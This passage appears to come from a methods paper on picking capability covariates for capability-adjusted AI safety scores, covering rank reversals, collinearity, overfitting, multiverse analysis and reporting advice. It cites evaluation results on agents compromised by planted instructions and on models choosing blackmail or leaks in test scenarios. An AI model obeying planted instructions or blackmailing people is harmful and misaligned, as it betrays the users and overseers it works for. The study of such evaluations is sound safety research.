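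| Nguyen and colleagues | 19 | MMLU-Pro | Resisting planted instructions | +0.28 |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 | Intelligence Index | Coping with faulty information, Toolathlon tasks | +0.36 |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 | Intelligence Index | Coping with faulty information, APEX-Agents tasks | +0.30 |

(Xu and colleagues describe their two relations as positive but weak; the figures in the table are rank correlations that follow from their published scores.)

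The table can't isolate the covariate's effect, because the models and safety outcomes also change from row to row. The two studies of planted instructions come closest to a fair comparison. They used different exams and mostly different models but found nearly the same correlation. That is mildly reassuring, but both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about −0.29 to +0.74 for the study of 13 models and −0.20 to +0.65 for the study of 19.

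Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the model family and its training than on raw capability. They point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Their conclusion may be right, but a correlation from 13 models can't rule out a strong overall relation. The covariate may also be mismatched, because ten of the 13 models ran with thinking off, and GPQA scores measured with thinking on would overstate their capability during the attacks.

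Nguyen and colleagues also report the number of steps a model takes on a task when nobody attacks it. Models that took more steps were compromised more often, with a correlation of about 0.50. Resistance to attack therefore has a correlation of about −0.50 with step count, compared with +0.28 for MMLU-Pro. A model that scores high on MMLU-Pro and takes many steps would get a higher expected safety score if the adjustment used MMLU-Pro, and a lower one if it used step count.

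The change of sign is real, but it is weak evidence about rival measures of capability, because run length is itself a doubtful measure. A long run may reflect persistence, or just inefficiency. Longer runs give an agent more chances to meet a planted instruction, but this probably doesn't explain the link between run length and compromise. If it did, the same model would be compromised more often on its longer tasks, and within models the correlation was about zero. Run length probably reflects some other difference between the models, and adjusting for it could remove part of what the safety test is meant to find.

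### When two models change places

People who compare models usually care more about which model ranks higher than about the correlation. Changing the covariate reverses the order of two models only if the gap between their raw safety scores lies between the gaps predicted by the two regression lines. For example, if model A scores 10 points higher than model B, and the predicted lead is 4 points with one covariate and 13 with the other, A looks safer than B with the first covariate and less safe with the second.

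Large raw gaps are therefore hard to reverse when the safety score is only weakly related to capability. In an extreme case from Wang and colleagues' data, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 have about the same average on MMLU and GPQA, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Scores on this test have a standard deviation of 26 points across models, so even with a correlation of −0.45, one standard deviation of capability changes the expected score by only 12 points. To close the gap of 80 points, the two models would have to be nearly seven standard deviations apart on another covariate with the same correlation.

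When a comparison is closer, the choice of covariate can change the verdict. Data from Xu and colleagues can test this on real models, because each of their ten models has both an Intelligence Index score and an ordinary score on the unaltered tasks. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of many software tools, one can calculate the share of its ordinary score that a model keeps under faulty information, then adjust that share for either covariate. These are the residuals for seven of the ten models.

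| Model | Share kept | Intelligence Index | Ordinary score | Residual, index (rank) | Residual, ordinary score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.9% | 41 | 24% | +16.0 (1) | +9.3 (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.4% | 61 | 34% | +11.6 (2) | +3.4 (4) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.4% | 63 | 32% | +11.2 (3) | +7.5 (3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.3% | 53 | 32% | +5.1 (5) | −5.6 (8) |
| Kimi-K3 | 71.9% | 60 | 32% | −3.2 (7) | −9.0 (9) |
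| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.2% | 58 | 12% | −14.5 (9) | +9.2 (2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.4% | 53 | 16% | −25.8 (10) | −11.8 (10) |

Qwen3.8-Max moves from ninth place to second when the covariate changes from the index to the score on unaltered Toolathlon tasks. It has a high index score but solved few of the unaltered tasks, so it looks fragile for its general ability but robust for its low Toolathlon score. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 28 points more of its score than Qwen did. The index predicts a lead of only 2 points for Sol, while the unaltered-task scores predict a lead of 34, so the two models trade places.

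The reversal is calculated correctly but is based on very little data. Qwen solved three of Toolathlon's 25 unaltered tasks. If it had solved a fourth, its ordinary score and the share it kept would have matched GLM-5.2's, and it would have tied for seventh after the line was refitted. The share kept is also calculated partly from the ordinary score, so this covariate isn't independent of the outcome. Its rank correlation is 0.77 with the share kept, but only 0.15 with the loss in percentage points.

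The other benchmark in the study, APEX-Agents, contains professional tasks from banking, consulting and law. Here the sign of the correlation depends on the capability measure. The share of their score that models keep under faulty information has a rank correlation of +0.30 with the index and −0.13 with the ordinary score. The signs differ because of one model, Kimi-K3, which has a high index score and lost very little under faulty information but had the lowest ordinary score of the ten, at 40%. Without Kimi-K3, the correlations are +0.16 and +0.20.

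There is good evidence so far that the choice between reasonable capability measures changes the size of a correlation. Changes of sign or ranking are easy to construct in theory, but those found in language-model data are fragile. Ren and colleagues report correlations, not adjusted scores for named models, so their comparison can't show whether any model changed rank when compute replaced the capability score.

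### Image classifiers with different training data

Image recognition has a better-documented case of adjusted scores that changed with the covariate. Researchers in that field adjusted for capability long before language-model researchers did. Ren and colleagues report that early research on corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for ordinary accuracy, but that later work moved away from them.

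Taori and colleagues revived the idea when they defined effective robustness. Researchers usually used accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the only covariate. This was reasonable while most classifiers were trained on ImageNet. Later models such as CLIP were trained on images and captions from the web. Their accuracy on other test sets was far higher than their ImageNet accuracy predicted, and researchers interpreted this as a large gain in robustness.

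Shi and colleagues questioned that reading in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). ImageNet accuracy measures how well a classifier trained on ImageNet handles familiar pictures. The same pictures are somewhat unfamiliar to a classifier trained on web images, so its ImageNet accuracy understates what it can do. When they controlled for accuracy on several test sets, chosen to cover the training data of all the models, much of the web-trained models' apparent advantage disappeared.

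As an invented example, suppose that accuracy on some new photographs is halfway between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on web images. Classifiers trained on ImageNet do 15 points worse on web images, so their accuracy on the new photographs is 7.5 points below their ImageNet accuracy, and the fitted line predicts that same drop for every model. A web-trained model that gets 65% on ImageNet and 75% on web images gets 70% on the new photographs, but the line predicts 57.5%. The model appears to have 12.5 points of extra robustness, which disappears once the covariates include accuracy on web images.

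The web-trained models' accuracy on the new photographs was as high as before, but the explanation for it changed from a special kind of robustness to ordinary accuracy on a wider range of pictures.

The same mistake is easy to make with language models, because developers train on different mixtures of text, code and agent tasks. Adjusting for ImageNet accuracy made CLIP look robust, and adjusting for MMLU alone could similarly make a developer's agentic skill look like safety, as in the example of Maple and Willow.

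## Using several covariates and reporting the range of results

Shi and colleagues avoided choosing one test set by adjusting for accuracy on several at once. A safety researcher could likewise put training compute, an exam score and an Arena rating into one regression:

S = a + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + b₃C₃ + residual

If two of the covariates are noisy measures of the same ability, adjusting for both leaves less capability in the residual than adjusting for one. In the earlier illustration, two safety tests with nothing in common except capability still had a partial correlation of 0.35 after adjustment for one capability test as good as MMLU. Adjusting for two such capability tests with unrelated errors would reduce it to 0.24.

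Adjusting for several covariates that measure different things narrows the question. For example, adjusting for both compute and a benchmark score shows whether a model is safer than others that match it on both, and a collection of 20 or 40 models contains few such matches.

### Collinearity

Two covariates are collinear when one nearly determines the other, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures the cost. Regress one covariate on all the others and call the share of its variance that they explain R². Then

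VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The variance of that covariate's coefficient is this many times what it would be if the covariate were uncorrelated with the others. With two covariates, R² is the square of their correlation. Three correlations from Ren and colleagues illustrate the range, but the resulting factors are approximate because these are rank correlations.

| Covariates | Correlation | VIF | Standard error multiplied by |
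|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rating and compute, chat models | 0.615 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MMLU and capability score, chat models | 0.832 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Compute and capability score, base models | 0.965 | 14.5 | 3.8 |

Suppose a safety score correlates at 0.7 with both compute and capability across 21 models, and the two covariates correlate at 0.965 with each other. Together they explain half of the variance in safety, a result that chance would produce about one time in 500. Yet each standardized coefficient is 0.36 with a standard error of 0.64, so neither is close to statistical significance. Someone who read the coefficients one at a time might conclude that capability had no effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, describe the same problem in psychology, where entering several measures of one trait shrinks the apparent effect of each. The shrinkage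 is worse when the measures are good, because each then accounts for more of the effect that the others would have shown.

Correlation between the covariates affects the residuals much less than the coefficients. Suppose the data can't distinguish a line that adds 5 points per standard deviation of compute and 1 per standard deviation of capability from a line with those two numbers swapped. For a model one standard deviation above average on both, the two lines predict the same score, 6 points above average. Most models are roughly as far above or below average on one covariate as on the other, so the data determine the combined effect even when they can't determine how much comes from each covariate. If σ is the typical scatter around the fitted line, the variance of the expected score, averaged over the n models in the fit, is 2σ²/n with one covariate and 3σ²/n with two, however strongly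 the two are correlated.

A joint regression estimates expected scores less precisely for individual models whose compute and capability are out of line with each other. With 21 models and a scatter of 6 points, the expected score has a standard error of 1.9 points for a model one standard deviation above average in both compute and capability. The standard error rises to 3.0 points for a model one standard deviation above average in compute but only half a standard deviation above in capability. Estimates are least precise for models like GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on probably less compute. The adjusted scores of these models also depend most on the choice of covariate, so joint adjustment is least useful for the models that make researchers want to avoid that choice.

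### Overfitting with 20 to 40 models

An extra covariate almost always makes a regression fit the safety scores a little better, even if the covariate is random numbers. With k useless covariates and n models, the regression will "explain" k/(n − 1) of the variance on average.

The fitted line also moves towards each model's own score. If one model's safety training adds 10 points to its score, only part of those 10 points appears in its residual. The fraction lost averages (k + 1)/n across the models, where k is the number of covariates and n is the number of models.

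| Covariates | Variance explained by chance, 20 models | Variance explained by chance, 40 models | Share of own safety lost, 20 models | Share of own safety lost, 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 11% | 5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 26% | 13% | 30% | 15% |

With five covariates and 20 models, a real gain of 10 points appears as 7 points on average. The usual remedy is to fit the line without the model and use it to predict that model's score. This restores the missing three points but makes the residual noisier. Leaving out all of a developer's models is better still, since they may share safety training and shift the line in the same direction.

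Both problems are reasons to combine measures of the same ability before running the regression. Averaging the scores from two equally good exams controls for capability as well as entering them separately does, and it adds one coefficient to the regression instead of two.

### Two or three components

Principal components avoid collinearity because they are uncorrelated with each other across the models used to calculate them. Using two or three also keeps more information than using PC1 alone.

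Maple and Willow, the two invented models with equal PC1 scores but different agentic skill, illustrate the benefit of adding a second covariate. With PC1 alone, their residuals were +6 and −6 on the test where agentic skill helps. Adding the second component to the regression brings both residuals to zero if its effect is correctly estimated at four points per unit. Zero is the correct result because the two models had the same safety training.

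However, the regression may estimate the wrong slope. Epoch AI's second component mostly separated Claude models from OpenAI's. Suppose one developer's models all score 1.5 on such a component, and the developer's safety training adds six points to each model's safety score. If no other models score nearly as high on the component, the regression can't distinguish the effect of agentic skill from that of the developer's safety training. Adjusting for the component is then almost the same as adjusting for the developer, and may remove most of the six points.

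Later components are also harder to justify. Kearns objects that principal component analysis is greedy: each component is chosen to explain as much of the remaining variance as possible, whether or not it matches a separate ability. A small set of scores may not support even one component. When Wang and colleagues ran parallel analysis on five measures for 18 models, no component passed, and they made no claim about underlying factors.

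### A composite matched to the safety test

Another option is to average only tests of the abilities that the safety test requires. For an agent-safety test, these abilities might be tool use, multi-step planning and following instructions. The regression still has one covariate, and irrelevant tests no longer dilute it.

Including irrelevant tests in an average can severely weaken its correlation with the ability of interest. In an example from Del Giudice and Gangestad, four tests each correlate at 0.60 with that ability, and their average correlates at 0.83. If two of the four are unrelated to the ability, the average of all four correlates at only 0.55, which is worse than either good test alone. Averaging just the two good tests gives 0.73.

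A matched composite usually contains fewer tests than a general one, so it may be less reliable. Each safety test also needs its own composite, so a model no longer has a single capability score that readers can use across comparisons. If the composite overlaps with the safety test, the adjustment also removes differences in safety.

Using several covariates also gives the researcher more freedom to choose tests that favour a particular model. One safeguard is to choose the tests by their content and their correlations with each other, without looking at the safety scores. Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that choosing tests this way can't systematically inflate the relation with the outcome, except in contrived cases.

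It isn't yet clear how much difference matching makes on real agent-safety tests. The average of MMLU and GPQA that Wang and colleagues used left 64% of the variance in the models' ranks on customer-service tasks unexplained. If the skill those exams miss affected safety scores, task success should still correlate with the scores after adjustment for the exams. None of these correlations, for R-Judge, InjecAgent or AgentHarm, exceeded 0.23 in size. This is only weak evidence that the missing skill has little effect, because with 19 models, a correlation had to be at least about 0.62 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

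### Showing the result for every defensible covariate

A researcher can run several regressions and report them all instead of looking for the best one. Multiverse analysis repeats an analysis for every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. One way to display them is a specification curve, which plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks under each one the choices that produced it.

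Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, include an analysis only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and isn't redundant. In one example, they test a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, gave 1,728 reasonable combinations. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant. Critics and defenders of the claim could each have published many analyses that supported them, but the full set showed that the claim was fragile.

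The same can be done for two invented models, Larch and Rowan, which score 72 and 66 on one safety test. Five covariates are available for the same 24 models, so differences between the results can't come from using different models. The slope for each covariate is the number of safety points associated with a one standard deviation increase in that covariate.

| Covariate | Slope | Larch | Rowan | Expected lead for Larch | Adjusted lead for Larch |
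|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.0 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 9.0 | −3.0 |
| Latent capability index | 6.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 | +2.4 |
| PC1 of twelve benchmarks | 6.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 2.6 | +3.4 |
| Knowledge exam | 5.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 2.0 | +4.0 |
| Arena rating | 4.0 | +0.3 | +0.8 | −2.0 | +8.0 |

Larch looks safer under four covariates and less safe under the fifth, compute, but this doesn't mean it has an 80% chance of being safer. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call this error the "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. The analyses may not be equally likely to be right, and they aren't independent. The index, PC1 and the exam probably share some benchmark results, so a leaked test could change all three.

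Adjusting for compute reverses the order because Larch used far more of it than Rowan. This is consistent with the other results, since Larch can be safer than Rowan for its capability and less safe for the resources that went into it. The three covariates based on benchmarks all measure capability, and their results range only from +2.4 to +4.0. If the exam had produced −3.0 instead, the capability measures would have disagreed about which model was safer, and the researcher would have had to find the cause or report that the order was unresolved.

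The range of results across covariates doesn't include random error in the safety test. If each safety score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.1, so even a lead of 4.0 points isn't clearly different from zero. The fitted lines are also uncertain, and a researcher can account for this by resampling the 24 models, refitting all five lines each time and applying them to Larch and Rowan. Resampling whole developers, as Wang and colleagues did, also accounts for similarities between models from the same developer.

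### When the right result is buried

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that poor analyses can outnumber good ones. Five decisions with two options each give 32 combinations. If one option is better for each decision, only one combination is right, or about 3%. With three options per decision, the share is 0.4%.

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a true standardized effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of covariates and four rules for outliers, giving 1,216 analyses. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant. Much of the bias came from analyses that adjusted for fatigue, which in the simulation was an effect of both inflammation and depression. Adjusting for such a common effect, called a collider, distorts the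 estimated relation between its causes, and here it tended to make the estimates negative.

An Arena rating can be a collider in a safety comparison. Capability raises the rating and refusals lower it, so if two models have the same rating and one refuses more, that one is probably more capable. Adjusting for the rating then makes capability and caution look related even if they aren't. The +8.0 in the table may therefore be a biased estimate of how Larch's safety compares with that of equally capable models, and it shouldn't widen the range.

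Del Giudice and Gangestad propose sorting the options before running any analyses. They group options expected to give equivalent answers into one set, leave out clearly inferior options, and put options whose merits are uncertain into separate sets. In the simulation, this left two sets of six analyses, one for each plausible view of fatigue. With capability measures, PC1 and a factor score from the same dozen tests could share a set. Researchers would leave out MATH by itself as a measure of general capability. They would put a general composite and an agentic one into separate sets if nobody knew which abilities the safety test required.

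Simonsohn and colleagues say their method is meant to reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, whereas disputes over covariates are usually about what an analysis ought to control for. Deciding on the question first can greatly narrow the range of results. Rohrer and colleagues describe a 2025 reanalysis in which Auspurg found that much of the variation in a large political science multiverse came from models that were no longer justified once the question was clear. In the table above, the five results span 11 points, but the three that measure benchmark capability span 1.6 points.

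Sorting the options gives researchers another chance to favour the answer they want. Rohrer and colleagues warn that, without preregistration, researchers may judge which analyses are equivalent by whether they support the desired result. Two research groups ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers and digital technology. One found that any link with well-being was small, while the other found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

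Preregistration reduces this risk. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) recommends registering both the list of analyses and the reasons for it. It calls an analysis defensible if it could survive peer review as the only one in a paper. It applies this standard to each combination of choices, because two sensible choices may not work together. For example, using three components may be reasonable with 40 models but not when the analysis is limited to the 12 whose compute is known.

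### What to report

Wang and colleagues recommend some of this for agent-safety evaluation. They advise researchers to state which decision a score should inform, adjust for a measured capability composite, say what the composite omits, and recheck the results as the set of models changes. A paper that publishes capability-controlled safety scores should report at least the following.

- The question. A reader who doesn't know whether "safer" means safer for its compute, its capability or its popularity can't tell whether a covariate was suitable or whether two papers disagree.
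- The covariate, with its version, date and scores, because publishers revise their indexes. For a composite, the paper should also list the tests and the abilities they leave out.
- The models excluded for missing data. In Wang and colleagues' study, the adjusted correlation between resisting planted instructions and avoiding blackmail or leaks was 0.28 with 21 models and 0.47 with the 18 that had complete results. Researchers can also try every possible value for a missing score. When Wang and colleagues did this for two models that couldn't complete AgentHarm, its adjusted correlation with jailbreak safety, originally 0.72, stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both models had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have included zero.
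- The uncertainty in the covariate. Two models whose capability estimates overlap may have no clear order after adjustment, even if their safety scores are precise. The paper should give standard errors or an assumed reliability, and say whether it corrected for the error.
- Results for at least one input measure and one performance measure, on the same models. The two have different weaknesses, so if a model looks unusually safe under both, neither leaked test questions nor efficient training alone is a likely explanation. The two results should appear separately, because their average answers neither question. Where developers haven't disclosed compute, the paper should give the comparison for the models with known figures and say how many there are.
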